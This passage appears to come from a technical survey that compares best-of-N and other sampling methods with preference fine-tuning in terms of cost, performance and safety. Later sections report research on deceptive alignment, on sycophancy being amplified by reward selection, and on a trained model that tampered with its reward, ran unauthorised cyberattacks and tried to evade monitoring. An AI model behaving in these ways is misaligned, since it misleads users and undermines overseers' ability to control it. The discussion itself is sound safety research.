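A method can generate fewer tokens than another and still take much longer. Suppose a model generates 50 tokens per second for each response. With enough hardware, 1,024 independent responses of 500 tokens are all ready after about ten seconds. A QAlign chain of 1,024 steps must generate its 256,000 tokens in sequence, which takes about 85 minutes. Particle methods avoid most of this delay because they extend their particles in parallel, which is why Power-SMC was so much faster than a Markov chain.

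*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why drawing a larger batch of responses in parallel can also take longer. Some responses may have to wait for space on the server, the batch finishes only when its longest response does, and each decoding step slows down when more responses share the hardware.

A program can use fewer draws by stopping once it has a good enough response. Let u be the quantile of the best response so far, meaning the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. One more draw raises u by (1 − u)²/2 on average. If a draw is worth making only when it raises u by more than 0.005 on average, the program should stop when u reaches 0.9. It then needs ten draws on average and returns a response with an average quantile of 0.95. Best-of-N needs 19 draws for the same average, because its average quantile is N/(N +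 1).

In practice the program has to estimate the score distribution from its own draws, so it saves less. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) reports the same reward as best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer generations. But drawing responses one at a time makes the user wait for each one.

Jacobson and colleagues compromise by allowing at most two batches. Their program uses the first batch's scores and running time to decide whether the expected improvement from a second batch justifies the extra generations and waiting. They simulated this with real reward scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set, but with artificial waiting times. When they ignored waiting time, the method matched the quality of best-of-40 with 10% fewer generations. When they counted each second of waiting as ten generations, the method reduced the combined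 total by 14% if waiting time grew in proportion to batch size, but by only 0.5% if it didn't depend on batch size. A second batch therefore offers little advantage over a single large batch on a server with plenty of spare capacity, where larger batches take little extra time.

### Access to the model

A developer may also have no choice between the two routes, because many providers don't release their models' weights. The methods need different kinds of access:

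| Access needed | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Complete responses | Best-of-N, soft best-of-N, ExpBoN |
| Continuations of unfinished text | QAlign, Agentic Monte Carlo |
| Next-token probabilities | GenARM, twisted proposals, VGB, power sampling |
| Weights or internal activations | Fine-tuning, AISP |

QAlign would not work through an interface that can only start a new reply. A provider can tune its own model for a customer, but then it decides which methods are available.

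### Stopping weak drafts early

Best-of-N uses most of its computation on responses that it discards, and many of these look bad long before they end. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt asking how to break into someone's bank account. One response begins by refusing, and another begins to explain how hackers work. The reward model scored the first response 2.92 on its opening and 8.19 when finished, and the second −1.88 and −0.50.

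Speculative rejection uses these early scores to manage memory. A response takes up more memory as it grows, so a GPU that can finish only 120 responses at once can start thousands. The program does the following:

1. Start far more responses than the GPU could finish.
2. When memory is nearly full, score all the unfinished responses with the reward model.
3. Drop the lowest-scoring share, for instance half, and continue the rest.
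4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining response is finished, then return the one with the highest score.

With Llama 3 8B and one of the reward models, Sun and colleagues' method reached a reward on one GPU that best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to reach. They also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the method's outputs with those of best-of-120, the largest pool that fitted on one GPU. The table gives the percentage win rates.

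| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-480 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4 | 73.6 | 55.5 |

The gain was smallest for the instruction-tuned model. Its responses are shorter, so the program has fewer chances to drop any. Some of the measured saving may also come from differences in software, since best-of-N ran on a standard library function and speculative rejection ran on a purpose-built system.

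Early stopping depends on early scores predicting final ones, although reward models normally learn only from complete responses. In one example with 1,000 responses, a perfectly chosen cutoff after 256 tokens would have saved 85% of the tokens without losing the best response, but nobody knows the right cutoff in advance. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how to generate training responses efficiently, finds that early stopping suits mathematics, where an early mistake usually ruins the rest. It suits agents less well because their success may depend on a late action.

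### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning

Best-of-N has been competitive with reinforcement learning since the first large RLHF projects. OpenAI researchers used both for summarization in 2020, and the strongest version of WebGPT, their 2021 model that answers questions by browsing the web, used best-of-N.

*ARM* (Pang, Xiong and Zhou, 2024) compared the methods on 7-billion-parameter Llama models. GPT-4 judged each output against a response that people had preferred, and the table gives the win rates in per cent. The second and last rows are models trained on sampled outputs, a method the next part explains.

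| Method | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries | AlpacaFarm instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised model | 52.7 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Imitation of sampled outputs | 62.4 | 57.2 | 41.9 |
| PPO | 63.6 | 63.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO | 67.3 | 65.8 | 46.8 |
| Best-of-32 | 70.1 | 64.6 | 45.0 |
| DPO on sampled outputs (ARM) | 77.7 | 71.0 | 50.1 |

Best-of-32 did about as well as PPO and DPO on instructions and summaries, and somewhat better on dialogues. But when the reward model is the same size as the language model, best-of-32 takes 64 times as many operations per prompt as sampling one response from a tuned model. PPO used default settings, so careful tuning might have improved its results.

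The most detailed comparison uses image models rather than language models. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to draw the right objects, colours and positions. If a perfect judge picks the best image, the original model needs about 7.5 images to match a single image from the trained one.

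No such judge is available in practice. When a vision-language model picked from 16 images, its choice was correct for 58.8% of 398 prompts, although at least one of the images was correct for 75.6%. A single image from the trained model was correct for 68.0%. These figures come from automatic judges that partly resembled the training reward. Human judges found a smaller gap between the trained model and the selected images, of 5.5 and 6.5 points in two checks.

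The average combines prompts with very different results. About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. For these, people found a correct image among eight from the original model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. For the other prompts, three images from the original model were enough if a person chose among them. Sampling works well when the model already succeeds fairly often, but it is a poor way to get outputs the model almost never produces.

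Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds of GPU time per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for one image. Generating one image with a trained model instead would therefore save enough GPU time to offset 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. The trained model took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train, so it would break even at about 267,000 prompts, though a newer training method would lower that to about 36,000. Stopping weak images early reduced the GPU time for best-of-16 but didn't close the gap in quality.

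The two approaches also work together. Picking from 16 images by the trained model raised its accuracy from 68.0% to 77.8%.

### Training on the best samples

Developers can also run the sampler during training and teach the model to produce similar outputs in a single draw, which is called distillation. The simplest version draws N responses to each training prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses. Developers usually call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using "rejection sampling" loosely.

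Fine-tuning on best-of-N responses minimises KL(π_N ‖ π), so a perfect student would reproduce the best-of-N distribution. If the student matches best-of-16 exactly, a second round of best-of-16 sampling from the student gives the best-of-256 distribution, because (F¹⁶)¹⁶ = F²⁵⁶. The two rounds use only 32 draws per prompt. This is efficient if the reward model is reliable, but the student also reaches over-optimisation sooner.

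Each training prompt needs one run of the sampler. With the earlier figures, drawing 16 responses to each of 100,000 prompts and training on the best ones takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Compared with running the sampler on every new prompt, the trained model saves that much compute after about 113,000 prompts, slightly more than the number used in training.

Once a model has been trained on sampled outputs, developers can't change N or the reward model without training again. Faria and Smith add that a single network has to do well on average over all prompts, whereas a sampler can use its whole compute budget on the current prompt. Training a model to imitate the best samples also makes no use of the rejected responses. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that a small model trained this way won 54% of comparisons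 with reference summaries, compared with 68% for a DPO model.

### Sampling better preference pairs

Liu and colleagues therefore use sampled responses as preference pairs. They argue that DPO should learn from pairs that resemble the output of the model being trained, not from stored comparisons between other models' responses. For each prompt, their method works as follows:

1. Draw 64 responses from the supervised model and score them with a reward model.
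2. Go through the pool and accept each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score among the responses not yet accepted. Continue until there are eight.
3. Pair up the eight responses, let the reward model pick the better one in each pair, and train on the pairs with a DPO-style loss.

As β approaches zero, the program keeps only the eight best responses. Liu and colleagues equate this limit with what Llama 2's developers call rejection sampling, and warn that it relies too heavily on the reward model. Of the four values they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), β = 0.5 worked best, although they judged this by the proxy reward.

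The accepted responses aren't exact draws from the tilted distribution, because the program estimates r_max from the pool and never accepts the same draw twice. Keeping eight of 64 draws also means that no draw's share of the data can grow more than eightfold.

The table compares three sources of training pairs for a 770-million-parameter model. For each task, it gives two percentages: the win rate against a reference text, as judged by a language model, and then how often human raters chose the output as the best of the three.

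| Source of pairs | Summaries | Dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored human comparisons (ordinary DPO) | 67.7, 21 | 24.0, 15 |
| Plain samples from the supervised model | 69.0, 10 | 39.6, 22 |
| Samples accepted by rejection sampling | 71.9, 48 | 41.0, 31 |

In the language-model judge's scores, most of the improvement in dialogues came from using the model's own samples, and rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. Human raters saw a clearer benefit from rejection sampling on both tasks. With an 11-billion-parameter model, the language-model judge's scores showed almost no difference on summaries (85.7% and 86.0%) and a 3.5-point difference on dialogues.

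ARM is similar but picks its training responses by soft best-of-N from pools of 32. It also trains on the reward model's probability that one response beats the other, where Liu and colleagues use only the winner. In Pang and colleagues' table, the resulting model beats best-of-32 with the same reward model on all three tasks. With these labels, the DPO loss is smallest at the tilted distribution for the β in the loss, wherever the pairs come from, so the model isn't learning to imitate the samples. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution may favour high rewards more strongly than best-of-32 does, which could explain the result. Increasing the pool from 16 to 32 draws raised the win rate on AlpacaFarm from 47.8% to 50.1%, but 128 draws raised it only to 50.6%.

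Because the reward model labels the pairs, ARM can also learn from feedback that ordinary DPO can't use, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. With simulated feedback of this kind, ARM still reached 48.2% on AlpacaFarm.

### Matching the best-of-N distribution

Three methods from 2024 train a model to match the best-of-N distribution. They use the known ratio between the probability of a response y under best-of-N and its probability under the reference model, which is about N × F(y)^(N−1). Here F(y) is the share of reference responses that score no higher than y, which a developer can estimate from a sample of those responses.

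Variational best-of-N estimates this distribution of rewards, then in effect runs RLHF with (N − 1) × ln F(y) as the reward and a KL penalty with β = 1. Bagirov and colleagues describe BOND as minimising Jeffreys divergence, which combines the KL divergences in both directions and so penalises both missing and unwanted responses.

BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, trains on the best and worst of each N responses. For the best-of-N distribution π_N, the average gap in ln(π_N/π₀) between the best and worst responses depends only on N when scores are continuous. For N = 4, it is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 5.5. Training can therefore push the student's gap towards a known value without tuning β.

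Like best-of-N, all three methods use only the ranking of responses. They also share its weakness, since a student model that matches best-of-N perfectly reproduces the reward model's mistakes at that N.

### Training for later selection

If the developer still plans to draw many responses after training, the model doesn't need to produce a good one on its first try. Bagirov and colleagues' method, which rewards the best response in a group, is designed for this case. It also reuses responses from slightly older versions of the model, correcting for the change in their probabilities, because generating new responses takes a lot of compute.

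When a checker picked the best of 128 attempts, the trained coding model passed an average of 71.8% of the tests on CodeContests, up from 71.0% before training. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the figure rose from 61.9% to 71.0%. With a single attempt on CodeContests, it rose from 31.7% to 37.0%, while a rival method reached 39.4%.

The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was small. With the same reuse of old responses, ordinary training reached 70.1% on CodeContests with 128 attempts. On LiveCodeBench, the new method reached 61.6% after one pass through the data, while ordinary training reached 60.8% after one pass and 62.7% after four. The new method therefore helps at equal training length, but longer ordinary training can make up the difference on some tasks.

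### Use in training pipelines

Large developers have combined sampling and tuning for years. Sun and colleagues say that fine-tuning on best-of-N outputs played a key role in aligning Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Liu and colleagues note that Meta combined it with PPO for Llama 2. Faria and Smith describe a wider cycle at Meta and Google in which developers tune the model, collect human preferences on its new responses, retrain the reward model and tune again. The new preferences cover the kinds of responses the latest model produces, which makes it harder for the next round of tuning to exploit the reward model's old mistakes.

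These accounts describe models from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may use a different mixture. It still makes economic sense to do much of the sampling during training if a model will answer millions of prompts. Sampling after deployment makes more sense for prompts where a better answer is worth many times the usual compute. A developer can also use it on a model already trained on sampled outputs.

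## The case for and against replacing fine-tuning with sampling

For a model that answers millions of prompts, cost is a reason to do most of the sampling during training. Developers who sample at every prompt anyway need another reason, such as a concern that training changes a model in ways nobody asked for. The strongest argument for replacing preference fine-tuning with sampling has five premises:

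1. Developers can write the behaviour they want as a reweighting of the reference model's distribution.
2. The reference model already gives that behaviour enough probability.
3. A sampler can get close to the reweighted distribution at a bearable cost.
4. The reward is reliable on the responses that the sampler is likely to return.
5. Leaving the weights unchanged avoids harms that preference training may cause.

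If all five claims are true, developers should sample from a frozen model instead of tuning it on preferences. The first four only show that sampling would work. RLHF and DPO have the same target distribution as sampling and rely on similar assumptions, so the case for preferring sampling depends mainly on the harms that training may cause.

### Whether sampling would work

The premise that the desired distribution is a reweighting of the reference model by some reward is almost always true in a formal sense. The formula behind DPO implies that a suitable reward exists for any distribution over responses that the reference model can produce, but it is difficult to find that reward without already having the distribution. The premise can fail for agents, because reweighting whole transcripts by reward also favours lucky replies from the environment.

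The other three premises depend on the task. Coverage is good when the reference model already succeeds on a reasonable share of draws, and poor for cases like the image prompts that specified a position. A few dozen draws may be enough if scores stay within a narrow range and β isn't small, but the number needed can grow exponentially with response length if the reward adds up over tokens. Strong selection exploits a flawed reward in both sampling and training. Sampling has a practical advantage here because developers who notice the problem can lower N or raise β immediately.

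### Conditioning a predictive model

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that training itself could be dangerous. It treats a pretrained language model as a predictor that has learned how the world produces the text in its training data. On this view, a prompt is an observation, and the model predicts what text would accompany it. The paper defines conditioning as any method that produces a conditional version of the pretrained distribution, which includes RL with a KL penalty if it behaves as the theory says. Sampling from a pretrained model with a hard filter meets this definition automatically.

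Their main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal of its own and performs well in training only because that helps it pursue the goal later. They expect this to be more likely when the intended goal is complicated, because training may then find a simple unrelated goal more easily. A good predictor already needs a detailed model of the world, and the goal of predicting the next token adds little to that, whereas satisfying human preferences also requires the model to represent what counts as a preference. Pretraining also gives a model little reason to learn about its own situation and doesn't directly reward long-term planning.

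RLHF may or may not preserve a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that an RLHF model is still a predictor, conditioned on high reward. They describe two ways this could fail:

- Predicting people requires some machinery for predicting how they pursue goals. RL might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs and discard the rest of the predictor.
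- A prompt gives the model its condition directly, but RLHF has to store the condition in the weights. A complicated condition might take more to store than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward.

Developers can steer a predictor by choosing a better condition, but if training has produced an agent with its own goal, a new condition may change only how it pursues that goal.

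The evidence they had in 2023 was mixed. The proof that the tilted distribution is the optimum of KL-penalised RL supports the view that RLHF is conditioning. But trained models lose variety, which is a visible departure from that optimum, so there could be other, less visible ones. They add that losing variety might even make a model safer, since a pretrained model sometimes produces text that no human would write.

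Some critics doubt that RL's effects are unique to it. In online discussions, one asked why RL should produce agents when training on text written by goal-directed people supposedly does not. The same critic pointed to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated outputs, which seemed to lose variety much as RLHF models do. If so, fine-tuning on selected outputs without RL would not prevent that loss. A sampler that leaves the weights unchanged avoids both RL and this kind of fine-tuning.

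### Problems with conditioning itself

Hubinger and colleagues have serious doubts about conditioning too, and several apply to samplers. For example, a high score doesn't determine why the text is good. Conditioning on either "This is a very helpful AI" or "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could produce high-scoring responses.

Very strong selection could increase the share of manipulative text that a sampler returns. Suppose a predictor gives each text a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a manipulative author, and texts by such authors pass a score threshold half the time. If other texts pass 10% of the time, manipulative texts make up only 0.5% of those that pass. If the threshold is raised so that other texts pass once in 10,000 times, while manipulative texts still pass half the time, the share rises to about 83%. The sampler would then return mostly manipulative text even though it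 had conditioned correctly on a high score.

A more speculative worry is that a very general predictor might assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation, and predict what the simulation's creator would show it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that conditioning can fix this, since any observation could also occur inside a simulation. They also want models to predict only humans, which limits the approach to tasks that some group of humans could do.

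The argument also applies best to a model that has only been pretrained. Most chat models have already been through supervised fine-tuning, and often reinforcement learning too. Freezing their weights prevents further changes but keeps any unwanted traits that earlier training produced.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, take a view close to the conditioning hypothesis. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, preference training needn't create a new kind of agent. But they leave open whether some agency exists outside the Assistant character, the possibility that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

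### Sycophancy under training and selection

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is one of the best-studied unwanted effects of preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked sycophancy in a 52-billion-parameter assistant during reinforcement learning against a preference model. The assistant became more sycophantic in its feedback on users' work and in its answers to questions, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

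Sampling with the same reward can have the same effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change for both methods. If g is 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, then

tilted distribution: change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

best-of-N: change in agreement = N × Cov(g, F^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance under the reference model and F is the share of reference responses that score no higher. (The best-of-N formula assumes no ties.) Agreement therefore increases whenever agreeing responses tend to have larger weights.

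Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 1 point higher than every correction. Exact sampling raises agreement to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.5. Best-of-16 raises agreement to 97%, because it returns a correction only if all sixteen draws are corrections.

Tilting can increase agreement even when the reward favours corrections on average. If all corrections score 1, while 10% of agreeing responses score 4 and the rest score 0, corrections have the higher average, so weak tilting reduces agreement. At β = 1, however, the average weight is 6.4 for agreeing responses and 2.7 for corrections, so agreement increases.

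Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. For each question, they generated and scored 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The agreeing responses were generated under explicit instructions to agree, so their scores may differ from those of agreement that occurs naturally.

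They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief. For the tilted distribution, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is β × ln(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. In the first example, this penalty is exactly 1. A sampler can apply it without retraining the language model, but needs a reliable way to detect both the user's mistake and agreement with it.

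### Where the traits first appear

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested which stage of training sycophancy comes from, using 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Most of the checkpoints had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers could read the model's probability for each answer directly.

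They separated how strongly a suggestion affects a model from how firmly the model held its answer. If the correct answer leads a wrong one by 3 units of log-probability, a suggestion that shifts the gap by 2 in favor of the wrong answer leaves the model's answer unchanged. The same shift reverses a lead of 1. A model can therefore change fewer answers because it starts out more certain.

The results differed between claims in the prompt and objections in conversation. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Across ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion, the pretrained and released models agreed on the direction of the effect in 196 of 200 cases. Further training mostly changed the size of these effects.

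When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user suggested a particular wrong answer instead, several models switched almost regardless of how certain they had been.

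This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training wasn't its only cause, and in some models it wasn't a cause at all. The behaviour increased at each later stage in the OLMo 2 family, but in the Tülu 3 family the supervised model gave in most often and DPO reduced the problem. QAlign's main test used a supervised Tülu 3 model as its reference, so skipping preference training would have left the sampler with a model that gives in more easily.

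Training also made models much more certain without a matching gain in accuracy. It increased the log-probability margin between the top answer and the runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty. A sampler that starts from a pretrained model avoids this change, but one that starts from a supervised model may inherit much of it. Yao and colleagues tested short conversations and single-letter answers, so longer discussions could give different results.

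The clearest evidence of broader harm comes from a different kind of training, described in Anthropic's 2026 post *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. Developers used reinforcement learning to train a large model on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It still looked aligned in tests without a clear grader, so ordinary checks could miss the problem.

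This supports the worry that optimising weights against a flawed reward can teach a model to seek reward in new situations. Best-of-N with the same graders could also return responses that cheat, but selecting them wouldn't teach the model to cheat elsewhere. Leaving the weights unchanged can therefore avoid a serious harm. But the experiment deliberately used hackable environments and wasn't preference training, so it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF or DPO causes that harm.

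### Removing the selection step

Anyone who has the weights of a frozen model can run it without the sampler. If the reference model gives harmful answers 5% of the time and selection nearly eliminates them, removing selection brings the rate back to 5%. An operator might do this without bad intentions, for example by reducing N to one during heavy traffic to save money.

Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar problem for conditioning. Trying a new condition takes far fewer resources than training a new model, so even if one team is careful, others with access to an equally capable model could still use it carelessly. Even a member of the careful team might run an unsafe query out of curiosity.

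A defender of sampling can reply that easy removal matters less when a company keeps its weights private and runs the selection on its own servers, where users can't skip it. Easy removal is also useful when the reward turns out to be flawed, because the original model is still available.

The objection also applies to fine-tuning, but less strongly. Someone with the weights can undo fine-tuning by training them again, but that takes data, compute and some skill, whereas leaving out a sampler takes none of these. For a model with public weights, this is a strong reason to train at least some of the desired behaviour into the weights, for example by using the sampler's outputs as training data.

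### Actions that can't be redrawn

A chatbot can draft sixteen replies and show the user only one, but an agent that sends sixteen emails to see which gets the best response can't undo the other fifteen. Once an action has affected the outside world, the sampler has to continue from the result.

Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem in Agentic Monte Carlo by running many histories in simulated environments. That works when a program can copy and restart the environment. Even then, selection may favour lucky outcomes over good decisions.

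The best reply in defense of sampling is that a program can select before it acts. It can draft several emails, score them and send only one, or try out a plan in a test environment. It can also require approval for purchases and deletions. But a score assigned before an action has to predict the consequences instead of measuring them, so errors in the score matter more.

A fine-tuned agent can't undo its actions either, and it normally acts on a single draw. It can learn from many simulated attempts before deployment, but so can a sampler's value model. The objection therefore applies only to methods that need to see several real outcomes before choosing.

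### Rare bad outputs

A high average reward can hide rare failures. A failure rate of one in a million still means 1,000 bad outputs in a billion responses.

Best-of-N is very effective against rare failures that the reward model scores low. If 1% of responses are bad and always score lowest, best-of-4 returns a bad one only once in 100 million prompts. But if the reward model gives some bad responses the highest scores, best-of-N returns those at up to N times their original rate. With N = 16, selection makes bad outputs more common overall if these high-scoring responses make up much more than 1/16 of the bad ones. Best-of-N is also less effective when an adversarial prompt makes most responses bad. If 90% are bad, all 16 draws are bad 18.5% of the time.

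A related weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning is that it directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when training samples that response, so training corrects a failure less often as it becomes rarer. A run that draws 100,000 samples has about a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million failure at least once.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a training method called RePULSe, which trains a second language model to find bad outputs of the first. The second model's target distribution is the first model's distribution reweighted by exp(−c × r), where r is the reward and c is positive, so outputs with low rewards get more weight. If c = 1 and a one-in-a-million failure has a reward 12 lower than every other response, its probability under this target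 is about 14%.

Each training step does four things:

1. Draw responses from the main model and update it towards higher reward.
2. Draw responses from the second model and use importance weights to correct them towards the low-reward target.
3. Lower the main model's probability of those responses.
4. Train the second model to cover the target, which changes as the main model improves.

The last step minimises KL(target ‖ second model), because a second model that found only one kind of failure would leave the others uncorrected.

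In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact total probability of listed offensive words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reduced this probability and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward.

Larger tests used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. RePULSe roughly doubles the computation per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very low-scoring outputs, most clearly where that rate was already low. It also seemed to make adversarial attacks less successful, though this test used only ten prompts.

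These results depend on the reward model that defines "bad", so RePULSe can't target harmful text that the reward model scores highly. The tests also used strong KL penalties and models trained nearly to convergence. With weaker penalties, competing methods given more updates did better. If a larger model already fails rarely, the second model may not find enough failures to learn from. A capable second model would itself be dangerous if someone stole it.

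One argument for sampling is that a hard filter blocks every failure it detects, and the system can refuse to answer if no draw passes. Training can't guarantee that. Neither approach handles failures that its scorer misses. A developer could also use both.

### Behaviour that the reference model lacks

Reweighting cannot produce a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. Neural language models rarely give exact zeros, but a probability of one in a million is almost as bad in practice, because best-of-16 would sample such a response on only about one prompt in 62,500.

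The defender can try to raise that probability with better instructions or examples in the prompt, or use particle methods to build the response in stages. Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities that pretraining already created. If they are right, replacing fine-tuning with sampling loses less than it seems to.

Reinforcement learning also needs an occasional success to learn from, but it can carry what it learns from one prompt to the next, including from easier problems to harder ones, whereas a sampler with a frozen model starts again with each prompt. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need the model to succeed first, because it can use examples of behaviour the model never produces on its own. If the reference model can't produce the desired behaviour at all, some training is necessary, even if a sampler later chooses among the trained model's responses.
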